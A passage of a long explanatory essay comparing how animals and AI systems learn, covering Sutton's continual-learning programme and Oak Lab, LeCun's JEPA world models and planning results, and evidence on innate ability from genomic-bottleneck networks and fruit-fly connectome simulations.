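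*The Oak Architecture*, the NeurIPS abstract of Sutton's 2025 talk, adds that every part of Oak would learn continually and every weight would have its own learned step size. But Sutton considers Oak out of reach until deep networks can learn continually without forgetting, according to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way*. Sutton and colleagues had already described the last steps of the plan as less concrete than the others.

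In July 2026, Sutton and Javed founded the company Oak Lab to build it. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that the company's algorithms are meant to learn without storing or replaying data. Its long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, like a human brain. Javed told Sequoia Capital that this is impossible with current hardware, because just holding a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton answers that computers improve about a hundredfold in ten years, so the equivalent target today would be 2,000 watts. His calculation covers only hardware and assumes that the right algorithms exist.

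The published results so far cover separate parts of the programme. Continual backpropagation has preserved plasticity in fairly small networks, and learned step sizes have worked on problems with up to 20 inputs. Sutton and Javed hope to combine the two into a much better form of continual deep learning within a couple of years. Javed doubts that they could add it to an existing LLM, because the network has to learn its step sizes along with its knowledge. They would have to train a new model from scratch, and he expects such models to perform worse than current ones at first.

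### Can memory and notes do the same job?

LLMs already adapt during use through in-context learning. Patel gave the example of a model that drops a failing approach to a mathematics problem and tries another. Sutton did not count this as learning, because the weights stay the same. But the comparison with animals depends on whether behaviour improves with experience, and sometimes it clearly does. GPT-6 Astra, for example, worked out the rules of unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games with no change to its weights.

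Javed accepts that context changes what a model does, but argues that context can only draw on ways of responding the model has already learned. Some people lose their sense of the body's position and at first can't walk, because walking normally depends on that sense. Over two or three years, they learn to walk by watching their feet. Their brains have to replace something that had been true all their lives, and Javed doubts that a note in a file could produce that kind of change.

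The robot tests suggest a similar limit. GPT-6.2 Astra had only saved notes and code to learn from, and it mastered the toy piano but not the dishwasher. A short program can play the piano once it has the positions of the keys. Notes and code work well for knowledge that a model can put into words, but less well for how an awkward plate feels to handle. This is only suggestive, since the models might have failed at the dishwasher even if their weights had changed after every run.

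### Can an LLM be the starting point?

Patel also suggested that pretraining gives a model reasonable first guesses, which experience can then correct. Sutton disagreed, arguing that a guess has to be about something and that an LLM has no standard of truth to test its guesses against. His objection seems too strict, because once a developer supplies a goal, such as writing a program that passes its tests, experience can show which guesses were useful. Andrej Karpathy has added that animals do not start from nothing either, because evolution has already shaped their brains.

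Sutton is right that nobody can show an infant which muscles to move, but his claim that animals learn nothing by supervised learning doesn't mean they learn only by trial and error. They also learn from one another, as some bumblebees did with the two-step puzzle box. Patel makes the same point about people, using an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. No one could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely, so each generation has to copy the last. Sutton agrees, but regards such copying as a small addition to trial and error.

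By 2026, the two sides had moved closer. Javed told Sequoia Capital that developers can do as much pretraining as they like, and that the real disagreement is over what happens afterwards.

### Products that learn from their users

Some commercial models already change their weights in response to use. The Sequoia interview mentions two from the coding company Cursor, its autocomplete model Tab and its coding model Composer. As Javed understands it, Cursor collects data from thousands or millions of users and makes one update from the batch. A large and varied batch reduces forgetting because no single example can change the weights much.

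Javed counts both as examples of continual learning, but inefficient ones. A user who wants to teach the model something particular has to compete with everybody else's data. An agent that has only its own experience, such as an animal, can't wait for a batch of data from many others before it learns.

Companies also have a reason unrelated to algorithms to keep weights fixed. They can test a model before release and know that every customer gets the version they tested. A model that learned from each user could pick up mistakes or unwanted behaviour at any time. Sutton recognises a form of this problem, and says Oak Lab's biggest ambition is a mind that keeps its own knowledge correct and coherent.

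### A missing idea or an engineering problem?

The answer depends on what the machine has to learn. Notes and long contexts can already store a client's preferences or the layout of a building, and updates from batches of user data can spread common lessons. Improving these methods seems to be mostly engineering. But Sutton's group has not yet shown that a large network can acquire skills from a single stream of experience and keep them for years without storing any of the original data, so at least one algorithm seems to be missing for machines that must learn this way.

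In The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton says that deep learning needs "fundamentally new ideas", but most of his own proposals are old. IDBD dates from 1992, and Dohare and colleagues trace the practice of generating random features and keeping the useful ones back to 1959. If these methods succeed in a large network, the breakthrough may resemble the transformer's ingredients, which were old ideas that somebody finally made work at scale.

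Continual learning would not be enough to match an animal, however, because a machine can keep learning all its life and still learn far too slowly to survive in a tree. The simulated ant with continual backpropagation kept learning for 50 million steps, but it had 2 million steps to get used to each new floor, while a fox squirrel adjusted to an unfamiliar beam in five leaps. The other half of Sutton's plan is meant to speed up learning by having the agent use its model of the world to try out actions before it takes them.

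## Would models of the physical world close the gap?

LeCun thinks the main thing today's AI lacks is a world model, meaning a system that predicts how an imagined action would change the current state of the world. In a lecture reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said almost no current AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that acting without this ability might be dangerous.

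The idea of a world model is much older than deep learning. *Chasing General AI, World Models Advance on Many Fronts* (Jiang, 2026) traces it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that the mind carries a small model of reality and uses it to try out actions before taking them. By the late 1980s, however, the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on such models, according to Quanta Magazine, and declared that "the world is its own best model". A robot with working sensors can look at a wall again instead of storing a description of it.

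Animals give some support to both views. A model with four turning probabilities and no map explains most of how a mouse searches a maze. But the spider *Portia* chose the right walkway on its first attempt after losing sight of the prey, which is hard to explain unless it keeps some internal record of where the paths lead.

### A child's eyes and the internet's text

LeCun's best-known argument for learning from the senses compares amounts of data. In a 2026 keynote, which Leiphone's *Yann LeCun's 10,000-Word Speech* gives in Chinese, he puts the public text of the internet at about 30 trillion tokens of two to three bytes each. A person would need about 400,000 years to read it all. A child's two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, each carrying roughly one byte a second. By the age of four, he concludes, the child has received about as much data as all that text contains:

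text: 3 × 10^13 tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 0.9 × 10^14 bytes

child: 2 × 10^6 fibres × 1 byte per second × 5 × 10^7 seconds = 10^14 bytes

The 5 × 10^7 seconds are about 13,900 hours, or nine and a half waking hours a day for four years, which is a little low but reasonable. Leiphone's figure of 60,000 waking hours can't be right, because four years contain only about 35,000 hours. LeCun may have said 16,000, which would give 1.2 × 10^14 bytes. The arithmetic works as a rough estimate, but it depends heavily on the round figure of one byte per second.

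However, bytes of text and bytes from the eye differ in usefulness. A child who stares at a wall for a minute receives 120 million bytes and learns almost nothing, because the view barely changes. Writers leave out most of what is irrelevant, and a sentence such as "unsupported objects fall" states something that infants need months to discover. But writers also leave out what they assume everyone knows, such as how a full cup feels when it begins to tip.

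Children born blind receive almost none of this visual data, yet they learn to talk, reason and find their way around. LeCun's own group trained V-JEPA 2 on over a million hours of video, about 70 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, but the model can do very little of what a four-year-old can. So the child's advantage must come mainly from how the child learns, what it can do to the world while watching, or what it was born with, rather than from the amount of visual data.

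The comparison does show that text is not the only huge source of data. But this is no longer a strong objection to the leading LLMs, which also take images as input.

### Why not predict the next frame?

An LLM learns by predicting the next piece of text, so the obvious way to learn from video is to predict the next frame. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses why this has been so difficult. LeCun worked on video prediction for at least ten years, hoping that it would teach a network that the world has three dimensions and that objects move independently. He was surprised that prediction worked so much better for text. An LLM can give a probability for every word in its vocabulary because the vocabulary is finite, but nobody can list a probability for every possible video frame.

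Most of the detail in a frame is also unpredictable. If a camera records the corner of a room, the next frame may depend on whether somebody outside the picture is about to walk in. A network that has to give a single answer will tend to predict a blur. Suppose a pixel is equally likely to turn black (0) or white (1). The average squared error of a guess g is

½ · g² + ½ · (1 − g)²

This is lowest at g = ½, a grey that never occurs.

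LeCun's remedy is to let the network choose what to predict. He compares this to the gas law PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure to its volume and temperature and ignores the positions of individual molecules. Physicists could not measure all those positions, and they don't need them to predict the pressure.

### How a JEPA learns

LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, in 2022. An embedding, or representation, is a list of numbers that a network computes from its input. According to Polytechnique Insights' *Will world models transform AI*, a JEPA consists of three networks: a context encoder, a target encoder and a predictor. For video, training works roughly like this:

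1. The context encoder turns what the model may see, such as the video so far, into a representation.
2. The target encoder does the same for the part that the model has to predict, such as the next moment.
3. The predictor takes the context encoder's output and guesses the target encoder's output. In a world model, it also receives the action that the agent took.
4. The distance between the guess and the target encoder's actual output is the error, and backpropagation changes the weights to reduce it.

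The model never has to reconstruct the picture, so if leaves flutter unpredictably in the background, the encoders can reduce the error by leaving them out.

The encoders can also reduce the prediction error by leaving everything out. If they produce the same numbers for every picture, the error is zero, but the model has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. Earlier JEPAs used several tricks to prevent it. For example, the target encoder could be a slowly changing average of the context encoder rather than being trained directly, which makes it harder for the two to settle on the same output for every picture.

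LeWorldModel, which Lucas Maes, LeCun and colleagues presented in March 2026, is simpler. It uses one encoder for both jobs and adds one term to the error. *Exploring Temporal Context-Aware Physical Grounding in Latent World Models* (2026) gives the formula:

L = average of ‖P(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

Here zₜ is the representation of the image at time t, aₜ is the action, P is the predictor and λ sets the weight of the added term. SIGReg compares the whole set of representations, Z, with a bell curve that is equally wide in every direction. If every image had the same representation, the set would have no spread and the penalty would be large. Cuth (2026), in *Inside LeWorldModel*, notes that an earlier method needed seven terms. LeWorldModel has only 15 million parameters, trains on a single graphics card and represents each image with 192 numbers.

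### Planning with a JEPA

A trained JEPA can plan without learning anything more. The user supplies a picture of the goal, and the encoder turns it into a representation, z_goal. The planner then searches for the sequence of actions that minimises

‖ẑ_T − z_goal‖², where ẑₜ₊₁ = P(ẑₜ, aₜ)

The planner starts from the current representation and applies the predictor T times, once for each imagined action. It can search simply by trying many random sequences, keeping the few that end nearest the goal and trying variations on those. It can also use backpropagation to adjust the imagined actions without changing the weights. In the design described in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the agent carries out only the first action of the best sequence, so it can look again before the next one.

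A VLA maps pictures and an instruction directly to movements like those in its training data, whereas a planner can in principle find a movement that nobody has demonstrated. But a planner needs more computation for every move, and its search will favor plans that look good only because of mistakes in the model. If the predictor wrongly treats a table edge as empty space, the route that looks shortest may run through it.

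LeCun considers this kind of search essential to intelligence and says that a pure LLM does none. He accepts that some systems generate many answers and pick the best, but calls this a very primitive form of search. He wants systems to search among representations instead of words.

### V-JEPA 2 on real robots

LeCun's group at Meta tested this approach on real robots in June 2025 with V-JEPA 2, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. The model first learned from over a million hours of internet video, with no information about actions. The researchers then used less than 62 hours of unlabelled robot video to train a version that also takes a robot's actions as input. They ran it on robot arms in two laboratories, where it picked up objects and put them down elsewhere by planning towards a picture of the goal. It had no data from those robots, no training for the particular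 tasks and no rewards.

The most impressive part is how little robot data V-JEPA 2 used. If imitation needs about ten hours of demonstrations for each task, a developer could cover only about six tasks in the time it took to record that data. The model seems to have learned much from the million hours of video that it did not have to learn again from robots. It also predicted people's actions well. On recordings of cooking, the right next action was among its five best guesses about 40% of the time, a record when the researchers published it.

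But moving an object from one place to another takes only a few steps, so this success is little evidence that longer plans would work. Small prediction errors add up because each imagined step starts from the result of the one before. Pictures are also an awkward way to give instructions. Asking for a tidy kitchen would require a photo of that kitchen already tidy, and a picture can't convey "be careful with the glasses."

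### Tests of intuitive physics

Infants learn about the physical world in a fairly regular order. According to LeCun, they tell living things from objects at three or four months and understand at around nine months that unsupported objects fall. Some eight-month-olds in high chairs repeatedly drop toys to watch them fall, and a helium balloon fascinates them. Psychologists use such reactions to test babies who can't talk yet. They show a baby an impossible event, such as a toy vanishing behind a screen, and measure whether the baby looks at it longer than at a possible one.

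This test suits a JEPA well, because its prediction error can serve as a measure of surprise. LeWorldModel's error rose strongly when researchers showed it physically impossible scenes, according to index.vn's *LeCun unveils LeWorldModel, a 15 million parameter AI model*. Its representations also contained an object's position and orientation in a simulated task, although researchers had not explicitly trained it to record them.

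A large error is weak evidence that a model understands physics, though. A model that has learned only that pictures change gradually will also make a large error when a block jumps across the screen. A better test would pair each impossible event with a possible one that changes the picture just as much, such as a block that shoots away because something has hit it.

### When does a JEPA recover the real world?

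A planner needs a representation that keeps different facts separate. If the same numbers mixed the angle of a robot's elbow with the colour of the table, a new tablecloth could disrupt the robot's plans. In May 2026, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero proved in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that one type of JEPA recovers the world's hidden variables, such as joint angles, under certain conditions.

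The training they studied brings the representations of successive moments close together, while SIGReg prevents collapse. Suppose each hidden variable has a correlation of ρ from one moment to the next. A linear function of the variables keeps that correlation, but any nonlinear part has a lower one, such as ρ² for a quadratic part and ρ³ for a cubic part. If ρ is 0.9, these fall to 0.81 and 0.73. Any distortion therefore makes successive representations less alike, so the best solution is an undistorted, though possibly rotated, copy of the variables.

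Klindt and colleagues proved that the guarantee holds only if the hidden variables follow a bell curve, at least among worlds whose variables change independently and in a fairly simple way. They tested the theory on images of a simulated arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from a bell curve, a straight-line formula recovered the angles from the representation with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. When the angles came from a program moving the arm towards targets, the best overall setting gave an R² of about 0.8 for each joint, and the true angles never explained more than half of the variation in the representation. Plans based on this poorer representation also took longer paths.

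This is awkward for robotics, because a useful robot spends its time pursuing goals. Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data through something closer to random wandering. The mice that kept exploring the labyrinth after finding the water may have gotten this kind of experience, though their turns were far from random.

The proof covers only how a model represents the world's state, not how it predicts the effect of an action, which is a world model's purpose by LeCun's definition. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that a second preprint from May, which benchmarked current world models, found them brittle.

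### A small text model against large LLMs

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, October 2026) starts from the observation that vision models and language models represent things more similarly as they get larger, even if neither has learned from the other's data. To measure this similarity, researchers take 1,024 images with captions. For each image-caption pair, they find the ten images that a vision model represents most similarly and the ten captions that a language model represents most similarly, then count how many pairs appear in both lists.

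A JEPA with 109 million parameters, trained only on text, scored 0.184, so about 1.8 of the ten matched. Qwen2.5-72B, an LLM about 660 times as large, scored 0.154. Chance is about 0.01.

A model of the same size as the JEPA, trained to predict the next word on text from the same collection, needed 42 times as many samples to reach a score of about 0.11. Balestriero and LeCun credit the way the JEPA's training pairs texts. The JEPA learned to give similar representations to two descriptions of the same image, so it had to ignore the wording and keep what the image showed. Next-word prediction in effect pairs the beginning of a document with its continuation, and these share an author's style as well as a subject.

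The French news report *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) describes this as a claim that the small model forms a better picture of the world. The experiment measured only the text model's agreement with a vision model, not whether it could predict an event or plan an action.

The pairs of texts also contained some visual knowledge, because an image-captioning program had written two of the three descriptions of each image. In a smaller experiment without the captioning program, the score fell from 0.107 to 0.060. *Platonic Reasoning* (2026), which followed in November, partly answers this objection with a JEPA of the same size that trained on Wikipedia and agreed with vision better than every LLM tested, up to 284 billion parameters. But an automatic search for the best agreement produced the method for pairing its texts, so this JEPA had an advantage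 over the LLMs on that measure.

A high score might even be a bad sign for robots. The October training discards the camera's viewpoint because captions don't mention it, but Balestriero and LeCun point out that a world model acting through a camera has to keep track of viewpoint. A representation that agrees well with captions could therefore work poorly for a robot reaching for a cup.

### AMI Labs so far

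Much of this research did not come from LeCun's company. He left Meta in late 2025, and his new company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, Tech Times reports. In June it had about a dozen staff and no product. Meta developed V-JEPA 2. LeWorldModel came from three universities and research institutes and a Samsung laboratory, and the May proof lists only academic institutions. The October paper lists AMI Labs as an affiliation of both Balestriero and LeCun. It is the clearest example of the company's published research so far. It contains theorems and experiments on text and images, but no experiments with robots.

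It is too early to count this against the company, because it expects its research to take years. LeCun said at Brown that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path towards human intelligence.

Other groups have started building on his method. In December 2026, Zhidongxi's *Zhicheng AI Releases a World Model with Tsinghua and Stanford* (2026) described JEPA Dots, a robot model with 39 million parameters. A world model that also receives instructions should predict the same result from picking up a red cup whether the user asked for the red cup or the blue one. JEPA Dots therefore keeps the instruction away from the part of the network that predicts what will happen. On 40 benchmark tasks, all of which it had trained on, it succeeded in 84.9% of attempts. Two other small robot models succeeded in 78.7% and 82.8%, so its lead over the better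 one was narrow.

### Models that generate whole scenes

The phrase "world model" now covers several competing products. AMI Labs' chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, has predicted that every company will soon use the phrase to raise money, according to *Right Once Drift Wrong*. Leiphone distinguishes three alternatives to JEPA. Video models such as OpenAI's Sora and Google's Genie generate pictures, and their developers hope that accurate physics will emerge if the pictures are good enough. World Labs, which Fei-Fei Li co-founded, generates virtual worlds with a consistent three-dimensional shape. Nvidia's Cosmos and Omniverse give robots simulated places to train.

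LeCun rejects generative models for this purpose. In French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he argues that most events in the physical world are unpredictable. The article adds that video generators mask this by generating made-up but plausible details.

But his argument about averages does not apply to most modern generators. They use diffusion, in which a network starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. Different noise leads to a different sharp picture, so the model can generate many possible futures without listing the probability of every possible frame. Invented details need not matter either, because a robot deciding whether to push a glass towards the edge of a table only has to check whether the glass falls in most of the futures it generates.

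Generated video has practical advantages too. People can watch it and see where the physics goes wrong, which they can't do with a list of 192 numbers, and robots can practise in generated scenes.

The main disadvantage of predicting the future by generating video is the computation required, since a planner may need hundreds of imagined futures before each move and most of the pixels in them are irrelevant. According to Cuth, LeWorldModel's compact representations let it plan 48 times as fast as its closest rival based on a large pretrained model. Realistic video is also poor evidence of accurate prediction, because a scene can look perfect even if a ball rolls a little too far.

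### Do LLMs already contain world models?

An LLM is already a very limited world model. Its world is the text so far, its only action is to add a token, and it predicts what comes next. It is harder to tell whether it also learns about the things the text describes.

In a 2024 study that Jiang mentions, researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for taxi routes in New York. The model could give sensible routes between two points but did badly when it had to make a detour. A driver with a map in mind would pick another street, so the model had probably learned which turns usually follow one another without forming an accurate map. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that LLMs often go wrong on questions about maps and physical space. She also complains that "world model" has come to stand for everything that current AI lacks, though nobody has established what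 such a model must include.

In 2022, however, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next move in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They could read the state of each square from the network's internal numbers. When they changed those numbers to represent a different board, the network's predictions changed to match. So next-token prediction can produce a working model of a small world, although it doesn't always do so.

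The best LLMs of late 2026 provide stronger evidence. GPT-6 Astra played unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games efficiently, which would have been very difficult without predicting what its actions would do. For a maze game, it wrote a route-finding program. Such a program works out where each move would lead, so it is a world model in LeCun's sense, even though it is outside the network's weights. His statement that almost no AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions therefore looks too broad.

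A short program can express the fixed rules of these games exactly, but not how a wet plate slides against a rack. The same family of models rarely managed to load a dishwasher. LeCun's case is strongest for tasks like this, where the outcome depends on contact and continuous movement.

### Could ordinary models catch up by scaling?

None of these results shows a JEPA doing something that ordinary models could not do with more data and compute. Picking up an object and putting it down was a good result for V-JEPA 2 in 2025, but by 2026 GPT-6 Astra could do this almost every time with a simple block, using conventional software to move the arm. The advantages so far are in efficiency: 62 hours of robot video, a planner with 15 million parameters, and text training that needed 42 times fewer samples to reach the same agreement with vision. These advantages matter because robot data are scarce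 and a robot can't wait long for each decision, but they may disappear at larger scales.

The advantage may also grow with scale, as the transformer's advantage over older networks did. There is a hint of this in the October paper, where the JEPA's score for agreement with vision was 0.037 above that of next-word prediction with 21.6 million training samples, and 0.073 above it with 900 million samples and a larger network. LeCun's group has yet to show anything similar for planning. The most useful experiment would be to train JEPAs and video generators of several sizes on the same video and robot data, then test them with unfamiliar objects and goals. If the JEPAs' lead widened as the models grew, that would be good evidence that LeCun has found something scaling can't easily replace.

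Developers may not have to choose between the two approaches. Balestriero and LeCun show that next-word prediction has the mathematical form of a JEPA with badly chosen pairs. In *LLM-JEPA*, Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) added a JEPA-style objective to language model training. In *Semantic Tube Prediction*, they tried to use a related objective to make LLMs learn from less data. LeCun has advised researchers to stop working on LLMs, but if these additions work at scale, LLM developers could adopt the most useful part of his idea and keep the rest of their method.

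## How much of an animal's ability is inherited rather than learned?

An animal's advantage over a machine may come partly from what it inherits. Mice in a labyrinth probably inherit good turning habits, and newborn chicks recognised an object from new angles, while simulated agents that started from random weights mostly could not. Sutton's continual learning and LeCun's world models would both change how a machine learns, but if evolution supplies much of an animal's skill, a better learning rule alone will not reproduce it. Researchers will also have to find a good starting point for the machine.

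### Ready at birth

In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. Spiders are born ready to hunt, colts walk within hours of birth and squirrels jump between trees within months. Even an ideal learning algorithm would have little data to work with in that time. Zador also cites an experiment with two closely related species of deer mice, which dig burrows of different lengths and complexity. Mice raised by foster mothers of the other species still dug like their biological parents.

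Natural selection can explain why an animal would inherit an ability rather than learn it. Suppose two species are equally capable as adults, but one has 98% of its adult ability at birth and the other has 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. The first will lose fewer young and breed sooner. Learning is worth the delay only if it leads to better adult performance, for example because the surroundings change too fast for evolution to follow. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the fruit grows.

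An animal's ability can't be divided into an inherited percentage and a learned one. Rats have place cells, neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular spot, and these form a map the first time a pup explores outside the nest. Rats inherit the ability to make maps but learn what each map contains. Zador's case for innate ability is strongest for insects and for fixed behaviours such as burrowing, and weaker for humans, whom he calls an outlier because they spend so long learning.

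### A genome too small for its brain

A genome can't simply list the connections of a large brain. The human genome has about 3 × 10^9 nucleotides, the letters of DNA. There are four kinds, so each holds two bits, and the whole genome holds 6 × 10^9 bits, or a little under 1 gigabyte. The brain has about 10^11 neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Picking out one neuron among 10^11 takes log₂(10^11) ≈ 37 bits, so a full list would need

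10^14 connections × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10^15 bits

Listing every connection in a human brain would take about 600,000 times as much information as the genome can hold, which Zador rounds up to six orders of magnitude. He calls this mismatch the "genomic bottleneck". The genome therefore has to contain compact rules for growing a brain instead of a list of its connections. A rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size.

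Zador suspects that the bottleneck is useful. A rule that has to cover billions of connections can't be too specific, so evolution may have kept wiring patterns that work for many purposes. The parts of the cortex that handle sight and hearing, for instance, have quite similar wiring. Zador adds that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours. That is weak evidence that the bottleneck is useful, because a longer genome does not necessarily contain more usable instructions.

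### A small network that wires a large one

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested the idea with artificial networks. They gave every unit in a large network a binary label, ten digits long in the simplest test. A much smaller network, which plays the part of the genome, takes the labels of two units and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produces the whole large network. Shuvaev and colleagues looked for a small network that minimises

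J = E₀ + γ · H

Here E₀ is the large network's error before it has learned anything, H is the size of the small network, and γ sets how much size matters. In practice they fixed the size and repeated three steps, 500 times in the simplest test:

1. Train the large network briefly on its task.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the large network's weights.
3. Rebuild the large network from the small one.

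The first task was reading handwritten digits. A small network with 1,973 parameters produced a large one with 636,010, a 322-fold compression. The large network classified 94% of digits correctly with no further training, compared with 10% for random weights and 98% after full training. With 1,038-fold compression, it still classified 79% correctly. In a video game where the player shoots down enemy ships, performance stayed excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression.

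Surprisingly, the compressed networks did not learn faster. On a set of photographs, they started at 76% accuracy and then improved along the same curve as an ordinary network that had reached 76% by training. A good start of this kind does not seem to be enough to explain how a mouse can learn a route from ten rewards.

The results for new tasks were mixed. Weights from the digit task slightly slowed learning about pictures of clothing, but weights for the first layer of the photograph network helped with house numbers. There, the network reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 when Shuvaev and colleagues copied the uncompressed layer. A simulated cheetah benefited most clearly. Without the bottleneck, it often learned to tumble or slide on its back, which earned a high reward but worked badly when gravity rose by 50%. With the bottleneck, it ran normally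 and adapted sooner.

These compressions are far short of 600,000-fold. The method also has a shortcut that biology lacks, because step 2 writes what the large network has learned back into its "genome", whereas an animal that learns a route doesn't pass the route on in its genes.

### What a fly's wiring can do without training

Researchers have now mapped every neuron and chemical connection in an adult fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. If a simulation of this map, called a connectome, behaves like a fly without any training, the wiring must contain some of the fly's skill.

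Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) modeled the fruit fly brain in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. Each simulated neuron adds up its incoming signals, which fade over time, and fires when the total is high enough. The model predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of the predictions.

In October 2026, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, added the nerve cord and a simulated body. Their network has 172,433 neurons and 11.75 million connections, and they kept every setting from the earlier brain model. One fixed rule turns smells and approaching objects into activity in the sensory neurons, and another turns activity in the leg neurons into steps. Twenty simulated flies, which differed only in their random input and starting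 state, searched nine arenas containing 32 sources of odour behind walls:

| Controller | Share of odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 95% |
| Rewired network | 18% |
| Random walk at the fly's speed | 7% |
| Recorded leg commands, with the senses off | 2% |

In the rewired network, each neuron kept the same number and type of connections, but the neurons it connected to were scrambled. The body and the two rules were the same as in the real network, so the difference must come from the specific wiring.

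Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 pathways whose role in living flies is known, and seven passed. For instance, sugar sensors activated the neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts, and bitter sensors suppressed it. Some of the failures point to information that a connectome leaves out. The neuron that triggers an escape jump could not activate the jump muscle's neuron, because in a real fly the two also have an electrical connection that the map does not show. When the researchers added that connection by hand, the pathway worked.

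The success in the arenas needs some qualification. The rule for the legs always produces forward steps, so the wiring did not have to produce walking. Two of the seven passes were for steering neurons that raised leg activity on one side, which makes the simulated body turn the opposite way from a real fly. In the unadjusted network, any smell activated 68% of the neurons in the main learning centre, compared with 5–10% in a living fly. Minnick and colleagues had to weaken one class of connection to 15% of its mapped strength before the simulated fly could learn to avoid one particular smell.

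Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, looked at walking itself. They simulated the leg circuits of two connectomes and compared them with rewired versions that kept more and more of the real structure. Rhythm turned out to be easy, since many rewired networks were more rhythmic than the real ones. But legs also need opposing muscles to take turns. Guan and colleagues scored this as the average of

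−correlation(activity that extends the joint, activity that bends it)

so perfect alternation would score 1. The real networks scored 0.31 and 0.17, while the best rewired ones managed about 0.15 and 0.08. In the real wiring, neurons that excite one muscle group tend to inhibit its opponent. The alternation disappeared when the researchers swapped inputs between the two groups.

When a model is trained, its performance may not show whether its wiring matters. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes a body controller that uses the fly connectome as its architecture and learns by reinforcement. But Guan and colleagues point out that even a worm's connectome can make a simulated fly walk realistically if the links between network and body are trained. The untrained models are therefore much better evidence about inheritance.

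Maps of the fly's wiring can't fully separate what a fly inherits from what it learns, because they come from adults that had already lived for a while. A fly's wiring is also easier for a genome to specify than a mammal's. Listing its 11.75 million connections at about 17 bits each takes around 200 million bits, and the fly's genome of roughly 180 million letters holds about 360 million. Most of the genome serves other purposes, but any shortfall is far smaller than in humans. So the fly shows that wiring can store skills, but not how a small genome can specify the wiring of a mammal's brain.

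### Animals and ghosts

Andrej Karpathy, the developer of nanochat, partly agreed with Sutton in "Animals vs Ghosts", a reply of 1 October 2025 that applied the argument about inheritance to LLMs. TBPN Digest's *andrej karpathy weighs in on whether llms are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025) reports his view that leading LLMs lack a single clean algorithm that could be put into the world to learn. People choose the pretraining text, the examples for later training and the rewards.

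Karpathy does not think animals learn from scratch through rewards. A baby zebra runs soon after birth. If it had to start by sending random commands to its muscles and wait for a reward, it would only twitch. Most of its ability to run is inherited through evolution. Developers are not going to rerun evolution, but they have a huge amount of text, which they can use to set billions of parameters to values that are at least better than random. In a passage that MarketNews reprints, Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution". Reinforcement learning can then build on the pretrained model.

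He calls the result a ghost because it comes from imitating human documents rather than evolving in the world. *The man who summoned ghosts* quotes his suggestion that ghosts may be to animals as planes are to birds. He still thinks developers can borrow useful ideas from animals.

Pretraining solves the problem of starting from nothing, much as worked examples did for Qu's small models. But it differs from evolution in what it passes on and how. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3's weights take up 350 gigabytes, more than 400 times as much as the human genome. They contain many specific facts that a genome has no room for, but they lack a zebra's sense of balance. This fits the performance of LLM-based robots, which can recognise almost any kitchen object but struggle to put a plate in a rack.

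Sutton partly answers this in the interview with Patel that prompted the essay. He accepts that an agent needs a built-in reward. For a squirrel it might be getting nuts, and for animals in general it is avoiding pain and seeking pleasure, perhaps with an extra reward for understanding their surroundings. He also thinks digital agents wouldn't each have to start from nothing. Every child has to learn about the world afresh, but developers could copy what one agent has learned into the next. Sutton expects this copying to matter much more than learning from people.

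Another point in Sutton's favour is that evolution is closer to his trial and error than to imitation. Evolution keeps what works, so a zebra's inherited skills have been tested in the real world over many generations, whereas an LLM copies text whether or not it is true. But his plan still depends on the first agent learning enough to get started, and he has not shown that it can do so in a complex world without either evolved abilities or human examples.

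### Systems A, B and M

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) propose a design that covers both learning and inheritance. They complain that engineers now do much of the work of learning for the model. Engineers choose the data, decide the order of training and check the results, all of which an animal has to do for itself.

System A learns by observing, as babies do when they pick up the sounds of their language. A procedure G takes a piece of experience x and divides it into an input and a target:

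(x_in, x_tar) = G(x)

For a video, the input could be the first two seconds and the target the third. Training then finds the parameters θ that minimise

average of L(f_θ(x_in), x_tar)

where f_θ is the network and L measures the error. LLMs and JEPAs both fit this description. System A can learn from huge amounts of data, but it can't decide what to look at next. Because it only watches, it also has trouble telling causes from coincidences.

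System B learns by acting, as a toddler does when it learns to walk. It looks for a policy π, a way of choosing actions, that maximises

J(π) = average of Σ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ), summed over the time steps t

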